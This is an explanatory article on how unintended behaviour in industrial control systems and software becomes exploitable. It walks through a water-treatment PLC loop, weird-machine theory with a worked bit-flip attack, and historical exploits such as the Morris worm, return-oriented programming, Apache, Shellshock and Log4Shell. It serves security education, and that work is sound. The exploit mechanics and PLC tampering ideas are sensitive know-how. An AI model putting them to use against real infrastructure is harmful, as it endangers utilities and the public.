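# Why unexplained behaviour in software-controlled infrastructure creates hacking opportunities

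## Control systems and the gap between intended and actual behaviour

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. It opens valves in waterworks, trips breakers in power grids and runs motors on assembly lines. Like other software-controlled equipment, it sometimes behaves in ways that its designers did not intend and its operators cannot explain. Much of this behaviour is only a nuisance to maintenance staff, but some of it lets an outsider make the equipment act against its owners' wishes. Because the equipment moves water, current and chemicals, the consequences can be physical.

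Before computers, panels of relays controlled industrial plants. A relay is a switch that an electric current turns on or off, and changing what a panel did meant rewiring it. The first programmable logic controller (PLC), the Modicon 084 of 1968, removed the need for rewiring, according to *SoK*, a survey of PLC security research (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024). A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets valves, motors or breakers. Engineers can give it a new task by loading a new program.

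### One control loop in a water works

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a scaled-down purification plant for security research. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes its six stages, each run by its own programmable logic controller (PLC). In the first stage, a motorised valve lets raw water into a tank and a pump moves the water towards a second tank.

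Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019) give a simplified version of the program for this stage in *HyPLC*. A sensor measures the level in the raw-water tank and sends the reading to the PLC, which compares it with two trigger levels. The PLC closes the inlet valve if the level is at or above the upper trigger, opens it if the level is at or below the lower trigger, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Similar rules govern the flow into the second tank, and another rule stops the pump if the first tank runs too low or the flow through the pump drops. The valve changes the water level, the sensor measures the new level, and the loop repeats.

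The PLC works through this loop once per scan cycle, reading all its inputs, running the program from top to bottom, and then writing all its outputs. A cycle normally takes 5 to 30 milliseconds, according to a manufacturer's manual hosted on ManualsLib. The length should stay constant. If a cycle takes too long, a watchdog timer puts the PLC into a fault mode.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, describes several other systems that surround the loop. Operators use a screen, the human-machine interface, to view readings and adjust settings such as the trigger levels. Where a utility has many remote sites, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system connects them to a control centre. Its server requests data from the field equipment at set intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), raises alarms and sends out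 new settings. At 10 milliseconds a cycle, a PLC completes 500 cycles in five seconds, so the operator sees only a sample of what the controller did, and that sample comes from the controller's own reports.

Engineers write the control program on a separate general-purpose computer, called the engineering workstation. It is usually connected to the PLC so that they can load the finished program.

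Some plants also have a safety system, a separate controller that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits. A simple version for the raw-water tank would be an independent level switch that cuts the inflow once the water passes a fixed level, whatever the PLC commands. According to NIST, full safety instrumented systems are typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a water works may well not have one. Designers historically kept these systems physically separate from other control equipment, although some modern versions exchange data with it.

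Engineers often sort these parts into the levels of the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places sensors and valves at level 0 and PLCs at level 1. Operator screens and SCADA are at level 2, site-wide supervision is at level 3, and business networks are at levels 4 and 5.

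### Why the equipment is old and hard to patch

An office computer lasts three to five years, but NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, partly because suppliers develop the technology for one specific use. A controller can therefore still be in use when the assumptions behind its design no longer hold. The first PLCs communicated over analog or serial lines, while the Siemens S7-1500, a current model, has up to four Ethernet ports. López-Morales and colleagues found no research published before 2007 on attacking or defending PLCs, which had by then existed for almost forty years.

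Replacing or updating the software is slow even for careful owners. A water works cannot casually restart a controller in the middle of the day, so it has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the plant need to test an update thoroughly before anyone installs it, and some systems must also be validated again. Many installations run operating systems that the vendor no longer updates. Owners cannot always add further protection either. NIST notes that older devices may lack the memory and computing power for it, and that owners who install another company's security product without the vendor's approval can lose their service support.

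Even finding out what a plant contains carries some risk. Owners often lack a complete view of their own systems, according to *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners that CISA (2025) announced. One remedy is active scanning, in which a tool sends queries to every device on the network. The guidance warns that these queries can overwhelm old devices and make them freeze or crash.

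### From specification to patch

A specification states, often incompletely, what a system should do and what it should never do. For SWaT, *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) lists a minimum output of 5 US gallons of purified water per minute, a pH between 6 and 7, and recovery of at least 70 per cent of the water processed, along with limits on conductivity and recirculation. None of these figures concerns tank overflow, so Garcia and colleagues had to specify separately that the level in each tank must always stay between a lower and an upper safety limit.

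The implementation is what engineers actually build and install, in this case the control program and the PLC that runs it. A bug is a defect that makes the implementation depart from its specification. Garcia and colleagues found one in the stage-one program when they combined it with equations for the flow of water and tried to prove that no tank could overflow or run dry. The proof failed. Suppose that the inlet valve is open, the pump is off, and a reading falls just short of the upper trigger level *H*. The valve then stays open until the next reading, after an interval *ε*. If the inflow raises the water at a rate *f*, the level can reach almost

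*H* + *f* · *ε*

before the PLC next has a chance to act. The tank is safe only if this sum does not exceed the upper safety limit, and nothing in the program guaranteed that. In the corrected version, the PLC closes the valve whenever the present level plus *f* · *ε* would pass the limit. Tests on the real plant had suggested that the original program was safe.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break a security property of a system. CISA and its partners distinguish security, which concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, from safety, which concerns physical harm to people or property. In a plant, a failure of either can lead to a failure of the other. If the PLC accepted a new trigger level from any computer on the network without checking who sent it, anyone who reached the network could violate the integrity of the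 setting. Such a flaw is plausible, since López-Morales and colleagues report that the designers of many PLC protocols did not include strong security features.

An exploit is a sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to break a security property. Here the exploit would be the message that moves the trigger level above the rim of the tank. The control program would still run as its engineers wrote it, and the tank would overflow. If the manufacturer does not yet know about the flaw, security researchers call it a zero-day, because the defenders have had zero days to repair it. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, such as by making the PLC check the sender's credentials. Once the manufacturer releases a patch, the flaw is public, and the plant remains exposed until its operators install the patch.

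### Three kinds of unexplained behaviour

These terms all assume that somebody has compared a system with its specification. Unexplained behaviour is broader and covers anything a system does, or that someone can make it do, that its owners' account of it does not predict. That account can fail in at least three ways, and each calls for a different kind of investigation.

Some behaviour comes from states that the designer never intended. Two valves and a pump have eight combinations of on and off, and an engineer can think through all of them. The computer that controls them has far more possible states, since one kilobyte of memory can hold 2 to the power of 8,192 different contents. Nearly all of these correspond to nothing in the design, and ordinary operation never reaches most of them. But a malformed message may push the computer into one, and an attacker who can control what it does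 next has what researchers call a weird machine.

Other behaviour comes from functions that work as somebody intended but that the operator does not know about. Some of these functions are inside the controller. *PLC-BinX* (Jia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the plant's engineers write only the control logic, while the compiled program that runs on the PLC also contains library functions, support code from the compiler and functions that belong to the vendor's platform. It is hard to work backwards from the compiled program to find out what it does. On a collection of 2,431 compiled programs, the tool that Jia and colleagues built identified without error which software had produced each one, but its precision was only 51 per cent when it had to assign each program one of 22 purposes. A skilled analyst might well do better, but few water works employ one.

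Owners also lose track of functions because plants change. Staff add a connection for remote maintenance or alter a setting during a night shift without updating the drawings. The UK NCSC notes that systems in operation often differ from their original designs, and that unrecorded changes may be known only to experienced employees.

The remaining category is faults that nobody ever diagnoses. A level reading jumps for a second, or a pump stops overnight and runs normally after a restart. Operators have good reason to resume production and often have little evidence to examine because, according to NIST, many older systems may lack error logging. AI models would add to the problem. CISA and its partners warn that the models' decisions are hard to trace, which makes their errors hard to diagnose. An undiagnosed fault may turn out to be an unintended state or an unknown function, but it differs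 from those categories because the behaviour has already appeared and the owners have come to accept it.

### What an attacker gains from knowing more

This leads to the general claim that anyone who understands a system's actual behaviour better than its owners do can exploit the difference. The UK NCSC takes a similar view in its guidance, which states that the easier it is for attackers to understand an OT system, the more likely an attack is to succeed. Because OT equipment stays in service for so long, what attackers learn also remains useful for longer than it would in an office network. For example, knowing the limits on a plant's settings can help an attacker cause a physical effect, and knowing which parts are difficult to replace can help prolong it. The NCSC offers this as professional judgement, without supporting cases, so the claim still needs testing against the historical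 record.

The owners also need an account of the whole plant, whereas an attacker may need only one behaviour that the account leaves out. López-Morales and colleagues reviewed 133 papers and counted 119 methods of attack and 70 of defence, which gives a rough impression of the imbalance. But these figures reflect what researchers choose to publish, so they are weak evidence of how easy attacks are in practice.

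Much unexplained behaviour, however, is of no use to an attacker. To be useful, a behaviour must be one the attacker can cause or at least anticipate, and its effect must matter. Garcia and colleagues compared four days of recorded data from the testbed with the original stage-one program and found 439 episodes, about one per cent of roughly 40,000 possible ones, in which the plant did not do what the program predicted. Most occurred during start-up or when the water slightly overshot or undershot a trigger level, and an intruder could probably do little with a valve that closes a moment late. Some may even be artefacts of the comparison, which used a simplified version of the program.

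Whether the overflow bug lets water pass the safety limit depends on how fast the water rises and how often the program reads the level. Suppose the upper trigger is 200 millimetres below the limit and the program runs once a second. The water then passes the limit only if it rises more than 200 millimetres in one second, which no ordinary inlet pipe could cause. If something stretched the interval between readings to a minute, a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a second would be enough.

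## How unintended behaviour becomes an exploit

Many anomalies, like the overflow bug in the raw-water tank, do no harm on their own, and the danger depends on what an attacker can do with them. Security specialists long judged this by experience. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, Dullien (2016) complained that the field had no clear definition of an exploit, so nobody could properly argue for or against a claim such as "a single-bit error is harmless". A year later, he supplied a definition in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* and worked through an example in which one flipped bit is enough to steal a secret from one program but is useless against another that does the same job.

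### From the intended machine to the weird machine

Dullien starts with the intended machine, the set of states and transitions the designer meant the program to have. In the water works, one state might be "inlet valve open, pump off", and a reading at the upper trigger level would move the machine to "inlet valve closed, pump off". By definition, the intended machine does exactly what its designer wanted, so it has no bugs. But it exists only as an idea. The real machine is a general-purpose computer, and the program makes it imitate the intended one, which is why Dullien describes programs as emulators.

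The computer has far more states than the intended machine it imitates. A sane state is one that represents a state of the intended machine. Several sane states can represent the same intended state, for instance when the computer holds the same records in a different order. A transitory state occurs partway through an intended change, such as when the program has written half a record. It must lead to a sane state before the computer outputs anything, whatever input arrives next. Every other state is a weird state. Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but a hardware fault that flips a bit in memory or a damaged copy of the program on a disk can also cause them.

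A program usually cannot detect that it is in a weird state. It keeps applying transitions that its author wrote for sane states, and each of them tends to produce another weird state. The result is a weird machine, an unintended computer that an attacker can program with inputs. Dullien explains that the owner of a server sees its code and memory as the program and incoming messages as data, while an attacker, who controls only the messages, can see them as the program and the memory as data. The two views are mathematically equivalent, and the difference between them matters only once the server enters a weird state.

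Nobody designed the weird machine. Its awkward instructions are side effects of the original program, which an attacker has to study to work out what each instruction does. To carry out the exploit, the attacker first brings the system into a suitable sane state, then moves it into a weird state, and finally programs the weird machine with further inputs until a security property fails.

### A server that keeps secrets

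Dullien's example is a small server that receives a password and a secret, both 32-bit numbers, and remembers up to 5,000 such pairs. If the password is new, the server stores the pair. If it already holds the password, it outputs the matching secret and deletes the stored pair. It outputs 0 if either number is zero or if there is no room for a new pair.

The security property takes the form of a game. An attacker exchanges messages with the server, a defender stores a randomly chosen password and secret, and the attacker then sends more messages. The attacker wins if the server outputs the defender's secret. After *n* messages from the attacker, the probability of this should satisfy

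*P* ≤ *n* / 2³²

which is no better than guessing. Even a million messages would succeed only about 0.02 per cent of the time.

Dullien then also lets the attacker stop the program once, at any moment, and flip any single bit in memory outside the seven cells that serve as registers. Few real attackers have such precise control. Dullien chose a strong attacker because a program that withstands this one will also withstand weaker ones.

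One version of the server stores its password-secret pairs in linked lists. It divides memory into groups of three cells. Each group holds a password (*p*), a secret (*s*) and a link (*n*), which is the address of the next group in the list. One list connects the groups in use and another connects the free ones. The table shows how the memory changes during Dullien's attack. Values marked *d* are the defender's, and all others are the attacker's.

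| Step | Cells 0–2 | Cells 3–5 | Cells 6–8 | Cells 9–11 | Free list starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker stores three pairs | p0, s0, n0 | p1, s1, n1 | p2, s2, n2 | free | 9 |
| Defender stores a pair | p0, s0, n0 | p1, s1, n1 | p2, s2, n2 | pd, sd, nd | 12 |
| Attacker retrieves s2, then s1 | p0, s0, n0 | free | free | pd, sd, nd | 3 |
| Attacker stores two new pairs | p0, s0, n0 | p3, s3, n3 | p4, s4, n4 | pd, sd, nd | 12 |
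| Attacker flips one bit, which changes n3 from 6 to 7 | p0, s0, n0 | p3, s3, n3 | p4, s4, n4 | pd, sd, nd | 12 |
| Attacker sends s4 as a password | p0, s0, n0 | p3, s3, n3 | p4, s4, n4 | 12, sd, nd | 7 |

Until the bit flip, every message is legitimate and the server is in a sane state. The set-up has placed one of the attacker's groups directly before the defender's, and the link n3 points to the attacker's group at address 6, or 110 in binary. Flipping the last bit changes the address to 111, or 7. The server will then read cells 7, 8 and 9 as a group, with s4 as the password, n4 as the secret and the defender's password as the link.

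The attacker sends s4, which they chose themselves, as a password. The server finds a match, outputs the worthless n4 and returns the three cells to the free list. To return them, it writes the old start of that list, 12, into the cell it treats as the link cell, which overwrites the defender's password. The attacker then sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret. The attack needs nine messages. Guessing with the same number of messages would succeed about once in 477 million attempts.

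The other version of the server keeps its pairs in a flat array, a fixed row of 5,000 positions that it searches from the beginning each time. This is slower, but no cell in the array holds an address, so a flipped bit can change a password or a secret but not which cells the server reads as a pair.

To prove that the flip gains the attacker nothing significant, Dullien argues that an attacker who cannot flip bits can obtain the same outputs with at most 10,000 extra messages. Suppose the flip changes a stored password. If the attacker knew the original password, they could have retrieved the secret and stored it again under the altered one. If they did not know the original, they do not know the altered one either. The replacement has to land in the same position, so an attacker without the flip may have to fill up to 4,999 earlier gaps with dummy pairs and later remove them, which takes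 9,998 of the extra messages.

Some flips produce weird states. Two passwords can become identical, or a secret can become zero. Dullien's slides add the case of a flip in an empty position, which the paper's list of possible flips omits. In each case, the server outputs a zero or something the attacker could have obtained anyway, or it overwrites the damage, and then it returns to a sane state. The bit-flipping attacker's chance is therefore at most (*n* + 10,000) / 2³², so the flip adds no more than about one chance in 430,000. The proof assumes that the program respects the guessing limit when nobody corrupts its memory, and Dullien leaves readers to check the list of flips against the code.

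### Why it is hard to declare a flaw harmless

Both servers accept the same messages and do the same job, and the exploitable one is only 66 lines long. Dullien concludes that complexity helps the attacker, because every operation in a program may become an instruction of the weird machine, and that a program can be exploitable with much less complexity than people commonly suppose. A PLC, with its vendor platform and library functions, has far more than enough. The example shows how much an attacker can gain from one flipped bit, but it does not show that every controller with a linked list is vulnerable, because Dullien assumes the attacker can flip that bit.

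Proving that a flaw is not exploitable is much harder than proving that it is. One working sequence of inputs proves that an exploit exists. To prove that none exists, an analyst must consider every way into a weird state and every path onward, on a machine whose instructions nobody has documented. Dullien notes that experts misjudged the exploitability of flaws in the Sendmail and Apache servers, and of random bit flips in faulty memory chips. His flat-array proof is encouraging, but it covers only 45 lines of code and one type of corruption. It concerns what happens after the program has entered a weird state, whereas a proof of correctness would show that no path through the software leads to one.

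Defenders often try to block a particular technique instead. Early exploits typically carried their own machine code, and Microsoft responded with Windows XP Service Pack 2, which stopped programs from executing code in the stack, an area of memory for temporary data. Attackers then turned to return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of code already in the target. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, compares the programmer's original error to one of many doors that lead to the same weird machine. A later defence, control-flow integrity, checks that a program jumps only to approved places in its code, but it would not have protected the linked-list server, which never jumps anywhere else.

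Such defences still have some value. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, an essay from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how successive versions of Windows reduced the set of addresses a program can jump to, and argues that this made exploitation much more difficult. Dullien worries that attackers may have to do the extra work only once, because they can reuse a way round a defence with the next bug in the same target. He prefers defences that detect a broad class of weird states and stop the program immediately. This is riskier in a water works, because stopping a controller can leave the process without control.

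A repair can also replace one unintended behaviour with another. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (Paykin, Mertens and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that outputs whatever number it receives, written in an imagined language without negative numbers. The translated version runs on a computer that does have negative numbers, so an attacker can make it output −5. If a programmer adds a check that suppresses negative values, the program sometimes outputs nothing, which the original could never do. Only a check that replaces negative values with 0 removes all the unintended behaviour.

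### Complex input formats

The term "weird machine" is older than Dullien's definition. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces it to a 2009 talk in which Sergey Bratus introduced the idea. Bratus, Meredith Patterson and Len Sassaman later developed language-theoretic security, the study of what kinds of input a program has to interpret.

According to a Dartmouth synopsis of the theory, every component that handles input contains a recogniser, the code that separates valid inputs from invalid ones. The valid inputs form a language in the mathematical sense. If nobody has defined that language, or if parts of the recogniser are scattered through the rest of the program, unexpected inputs are likely to reach code that cannot handle them.

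The simplest formats are regular languages, which a finite-state machine can check. A message with one register number and one value in a fixed range would be regular. Formats with nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, can require a context-free language, whose recogniser needs a stack to track which brackets are still open. The synopsis advises protocol designers to use nothing more complex than these two kinds of language, because their recognisers can be generated automatically and are the easiest to get right.

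If the input can express arbitrary programs, no general procedure can separate all safe inputs from unsafe ones. Such a procedure would solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, and mathematicians have proved that no general solution exists. Similarly, when two devices must interpret every message identically, no general method can verify that their recognisers agree if the message format is sufficiently complex.

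PLCs accept entire control programs as input, so predicting what an input will do raises the halting problem. Strictly speaking, that problem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A PLC's memory is finite, so someone could in principle check every state, but there are far too many to check in practice.

Simple input formats do not prevent every exploit, however. Dullien's servers accept nothing more complicated than two 32-bit numbers, and one of them still leaks its secret after a memory fault. Language-theoretic security addresses malformed messages that can put a program into a weird state, but it helps less against failing hardware or mistakes deeper in the program.

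### Exploits as insecure compilation

Programmers usually write in a high-level language, and a compiler translates the program into a lower-level one. Paykin and colleagues define an exploit as an attack that makes the translated program behave in a way that no input or surrounding code could produce in the original language. They call the collection of all such behaviours the weird machine.

One example is a database query. In the original program, a user supplies an integer and receives the record with that number. The translated program accepts text and pastes it into the query. An attacker enters a number followed by a condition that is always true, and the database returns every record in the table.

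An attacker can also exploit the time a program takes to check a password, if the program compares the guess with the real password character by character and stops at the first difference. Nothing in the original language reveals how long this takes, but someone using the real computer can measure it, and a slower rejection means that more characters were correct. For eight letters from an alphabet of 26, the attacker needs at most 208 guesses, plus a few to find the length, while blind guessing could take almost 209 billion.

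Paykin and colleagues' definition concerns behaviour, whereas Dullien's concerns states, so some cases count as exploits under only one of them. If a program reaches an ordinary result by a strange internal route, Paykin and colleagues do not count it as an exploit. If an attacker moves a system between two sane states that the intended machine does not connect, they do, but Dullien's definition excludes the case because no weird state is involved. This addition is useful for control systems. Suppose that a pump may start only after an operator's command. If an attacker starts it without one, the PLC is in the ordinary state "pump on", but at the wrong moment.

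### Designed features that combine badly

Functions that each work as documented can produce an unintended result when combined. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on a cipher. Older versions of the protocol allow renegotiation, a new handshake on the same connection, which can change the cipher.

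Collins and colleagues wrote a server whose policy is to release a secret only over a connection with a strong, 256-bit cipher. It checks the cipher after the first handshake, records its approval and never checks again. Their attacking client connects with a strong cipher, renegotiates to a weaker one and requests the secret. The server released it in every trial, without any malformed message or corrupted memory. In Dullien's terms, the first handshake is the set-up, renegotiation puts the server in a state that the policy does not include (an approved connection with a weak cipher), and the request for the secret is the whole program.

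The researchers also built a monitor from almost the same library functions as the vulnerable server. The difference is that the monitor compares the connection with its original properties every time it reads data, so it detected the change at the first read after renegotiation.

As a practical attack, though, the demonstration is weak. The researchers put the flaw into the server themselves and configured it to accept a very wide range of ciphers. They used OpenSSL 1.1.1w, a version of a common TLS library that no longer receives security updates, and ran everything on a local network. TLS 1.3, the current version, removed renegotiation, and they did not test the mechanism that replaced it. The attacker also gains little, because the stated policy would have let the client get the same secret over the strong connection. Collins and colleagues call the attack an authentication bypass, but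 it evades a rule about encryption rather than an identity check.

Earlier cases they cite are more worrying. Beurdouche and colleagues found that popular TLS libraries accepted messages in orders the protocol's designers never intended, some of which bypassed authentication. A flaw reported in 2020 in a Java implementation of TLS also let clients skip authentication.

Collins and colleagues also make the larger claim that TLS libraries are Turing-complete, meaning that they can in principle carry out any computation, though they acknowledge that their proofs are only sketches. The claim applies equally to the vulnerable server and to the monitor, so it can't be used to distinguish a dangerous program from a safe one. In earlier slides, Dullien criticised Turing-completeness as a measure of an attack because what matters is whether a security property fails.

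### When an anomaly is exploitable

Dullien's definition can be turned into a checklist for an anomaly in a real system:

1. Can an attacker reach it? They must be able to cause the anomaly, or at least predict it, from a position they could realistically obtain.
2. Can they steer it? Their inputs or their timing must influence what the system does before it returns to normal.
3. Can they break a security property through it? Some result within their control must violate confidentiality, integrity or availability.

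Trail of Bits proposes a similar order of work for code fragments, in which analysts determine what side effects a fragment has and whether an attacker can reach it.

The flat-array server fails the second test because an attacker can put it into a weird state but has almost no influence over what happens next. Most of the deviations that Garcia and colleagues found in the water testbed probably fail the second or third test. An old controller that freezes when it receives a network scan is more serious than it looks, because the freeze is already a loss of availability and the attacker needs hardly any control over what happens next.

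Engineers can set an anomaly aside if the answer to any one of these questions is a firm "no", but "nobody has found a way" doesn't count as one. An answer can also become wrong when the system changes. An engineer may have been right to call a fault unreachable when the PLC had only a serial cable, but wrong once somebody connected the PLC to a network for remote maintenance.

### Systems without a written intended machine

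One objection is that most real systems have no written intended machine, so nobody can say which of their states are sane and which are weird. Dullien observes that programmers often work from a highly incomplete specification or none at all. Trail of Bits raises the same difficulty when it asks how anyone can find violations of a contract without knowing what the contract is.

This is a greater problem for defenders than for attackers. Anyone who agrees that the server should not reveal the secret can recognise Dullien's linked-list attack as an exploit. Similarly, the owners of a water works can say, without describing every state of the PLC, that a tank must never overflow. One such property is enough to identify an attack that violates it, but showing that the controller has no other dangerous behaviour requires an account of everything the controller can do.

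Paykin and colleagues partly solve this by treating the program's source code as the statement of its author's intent. Source code at least exists, and its language has defined rules. But the source code can be wrong. The overflow bug was in the control program, so a PLC that executed the program correctly would pass their test while the tank overflowed. They acknowledge that, similarly, a program that stores passwords unprotected would count as unexploitable if its author wrote it that way.

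A formal specification does not remove the difficulty either. Vanegue (2014), in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, studied programs that come with a proof of their own safety, which the receiving computer checks against a written policy. He found that weird machines can still arise when the proof does not cover enough of the program's possible behaviour to rule out untrusted computation.

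## Flaws once judged harmless, from the Morris worm to processor design

Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) argue in *Exploit Programming* that every successful exploit is evidence that somebody misunderstood what a system could compute. Often that person was the software's author or a specialist who had already examined the flaw.

### The Morris worm and the stack overflow

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, on the internet. It is often said to have infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those then connected, but that figure was only ever a rough guess.

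The Morris worm broke into some machines through fingerd, a small Unix service that reported who was logged in. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address, which marks where to resume, on the stack near the function's temporary data. Fingerd reserved 512 bytes of the stack for each request and read it into them with a library function that didn't check the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra 24 overwrote the return address. When the function finished, the processor jumped to machine code inside the request.

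Programmers had mostly treated an overlong input as the caller's mistake, which at worst would crash the program. A study for the US Air Force had described this kind of attack in 1972, but the worm was its first wide use, according to IISc's lecture slides *Buffer Overflows and Defenses* (2021). The worm also exploited a debugging command in Sendmail, a program that delivers email. The command, which Sendmail's developers had added for testing, let a remote sender run programs on the machine. Many sites had it enabled without knowing.

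The US Defense Department responded by funding CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate the handling of such incidents. Vendors repaired fingerd, but programmers went on making the same mistake elsewhere. According to a count cited in lecture slides from UT Austin, 87 of 126 CERT advisories from 2000 to 2004 concerned memory corruption. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm used an overflow in a Microsoft database server to infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes.

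### Exploits without their own code

In 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 stopped programs from executing code on the stack, but attackers had known a way round this defence since 1997.

In 1997, a researcher known as Solar Designer wrote an exploit that contained no code. It overwrote the return address with the location of a function in the standard C library, which almost every program loads, and arranged the stack so that this function would start a command shell. Tim Newsham chained several library calls in 2000, and within half a year Gerardo Richarte presented a way to write almost any program like this. Bratus and colleagues recall that many people nevertheless regarded the technique as a trick for defeating one defence.

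Hovav Shacham showed in 2007 that removing the most dangerous functions from the library, which had seemed a possible defence, would not limit what an attacker could do. His technique, return-oriented programming, uses short runs of instructions, each ending in a return, rather than complete functions. Each return sends the processor to the next address on the stack, so a list of addresses works as a program. On x86 processors, whose instructions vary in length, jumping into the middle of one instruction can produce a different one that no programmer or compiler put there. Shacham found enough fragments in an ordinary C library to carry out any computation.

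These fragments help only an attacker who knows where they are. Operating systems therefore load code at random addresses, which makes exploits harder to write but does not fix the original overflow.

### Format strings

C programs usually print text with a function called printf. Its first argument, the format string, mixes ordinary text with placeholders for values that the program supplies separately. Programmers often passed a user's text directly as the format string, because the text printed correctly in ordinary tests. But if the text contains placeholders, printf reads whatever is on the stack in place of the missing values.

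This seemed likely only to print rubbish, or perhaps crash the program. But the placeholder *%n* writes the number of characters printed so far to an address in memory, instead of printing anything. Bratus and colleagues explain that printf also takes this address from the stack. Someone who controls the text can therefore choose the number by varying the length of the output, and can often influence the address. Few programmers understood this until 2000, when an exploit for WU-FTPD, a popular file server, made the problem widely known.

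The *%n* placeholder did what the C language's documentation described. Compilers now warn about format strings that come from outside the program, and Android's C library no longer supports *%n*.

### The Apache crash that did not happen

The clearest expert misjudgement concerned a flaw in Apache, the web server that ran more than 63 per cent of active websites in 2002. Browsers can send data to a web server in chunks, each with a stated length. Apache misread very large lengths as negative numbers, which passed the check that a chunk was no bigger than the space available. Internet Security Systems announced the flaw in *Remote Compromise Vulnerability in Apache HTTP Server* (2002). The company had confirmed that attackers could exploit it on Windows but mistakenly thought success "unlikely" on most Unix systems.

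In the Apache project's own advisory, *Apache httpd*, written the same day, Cox (2002) said he expected attackers to be able to run code on some 64-bit systems, but that on 32-bit Unix the overflow would cause a memory violation and simply terminate the process. This was a reasonable argument, because a length of −146, read as a positive 32-bit number, is 4,294,967,150. Copying four gigabytes onto the stack must soon reach memory that the process may not touch, and the operating system then stops the process.

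Within five days, a group called Gobbles had published a working exploit for 32-bit systems, and the Apache Software Foundation withdrew its claim that they were safe. Laurie (2002) analysed the attack in *Apache Vulnerability through a Proxy?* and found that it depended on how OpenBSD and FreeBSD copied memory:

1. The copying routine worked backwards from the end of the data, four bytes at a time. The length was not a multiple of four, so the routine first copied two leftover bytes separately.
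2. The attacker had arranged for these two bytes to land on the stored length itself. They replaced its upper half with zeros.
3. The routine then read the length again before the main copy. It was now 65,390, which was small enough to avoid the memory violation but large enough to overwrite several return addresses.

Laurie wrote that he "boggled" when he first saw this in a debugger. Cox had argued on specific grounds that the process would crash, rather than just saying that nobody had found a way to exploit the flaw. His argument failed because of a speed optimisation in a different piece of software, which reading Apache's code would not have revealed. Cox also warned that the first patch, from Internet Security Systems, did not fix the flaw.

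The exploit did not automatically work on every operating system. Dyck (2002) reported in *A Bad, Bad Situation* that Gobbles also claimed success against Solaris and Linux. Laurie could not see how the Linux attack would work, because Linux's standard library did not have the same weakness.

### Sendmail and a single zero byte

A Sendmail flaw from March 2003 is a weaker example, though security specialists often mention it alongside these cases. The flaw, a buffer overflow, had gone unnoticed for years in a function meant as a security mechanism. The official warning, the CERT Coordination Center's *Remote Buffer Overflow in Sendmail* (2003), described it as remotely exploitable and said an attacker would typically gain root privileges, which give full control of the machine. A Polish group called Last Stage of Delirium published a demonstration of the flaw but tentatively played down its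 severity, according to The Register's *LSD puts Sendmail bug under the microscope* (2003).

The group had also written that it could not rule out another way to take control of the program. Allman (2003), Sendmail's original author, repeated this in his reply, *Technical analysis of the remote sendmail vulnerability*. He told administrators not to relax if the overflow failed to crash their version, because an attacker might alter some other security-relevant variable. Everyone involved was therefore fairly careful, and the case mostly shows that a harmless-looking test result proves little.

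In 2014, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, reported that the GNU C library, used by most Linux systems, could write one byte past the end of a block of memory. The byte was always zero, so an attacker could not choose its value. Sceptics doubted that anyone could exploit the bug, noting that the library also checked its memory records for signs of damage.

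Ormandy's colleague Chris Evans published an exploit that August. The library stores the size of each block directly before its contents, and the same field contains a marker that shows whether the preceding block is in use. A zero in the wrong place changes the size and clears the marker. The library then manages memory using incorrect records, which Evans exploited to gain full control of a 32-bit Linux system from an ordinary user account.

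The bug was in a feature for loading extra modules that convert text between character sets. The library's maintainers removed the feature, noting that it had not worked for more than a decade.

### Features that users did not know about

A correct belief about software can become false as the software changes. Bratus and colleagues recall the "Good Times" hoax of the 1990s, which warned that just reading a certain email would harm the computer. Experts laughed because email was then plain text and could not run code. A few years later, email programs displayed web pages and ran active content, and the same experts were telling people not to open messages from strangers.

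Something similar happened to Bash, the command interpreter on most Linux systems. Since 1989, one Bash process had been able to pass functions to another through environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program gives to any program it starts. The new process searched these variables for function definitions and ran them through its interpreter. This was reasonable when one user controlled both processes, but web servers later began putting parts of visitors' requests into environment variables before starting a script.

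In September 2014, Stéphane Chazelas discovered that when Bash read a function definition from an environment variable, it also executed any commands that followed. This let strangers run commands on many web servers by adding them to a request. The flaw became known as Shellshock. Executing the extra commands was a bug, but Bash imported functions by design, and few administrators knew that it did. The first patch corrected the bug Chazelas had reported, but researchers quickly found other mistakes in the same code. A later patch made Bash accept functions only from variables with special names, which visitors to a website cannot normally create.

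Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. In 2013, Log4j's developers added a feature that could look up a value on another server when a log entry contained a reference to it. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported that this also worked for references supplied by outsiders. If a program recorded usernames, a visitor could enter a reference to their own server as their username, and Log4j could then fetch code from that server and run it.

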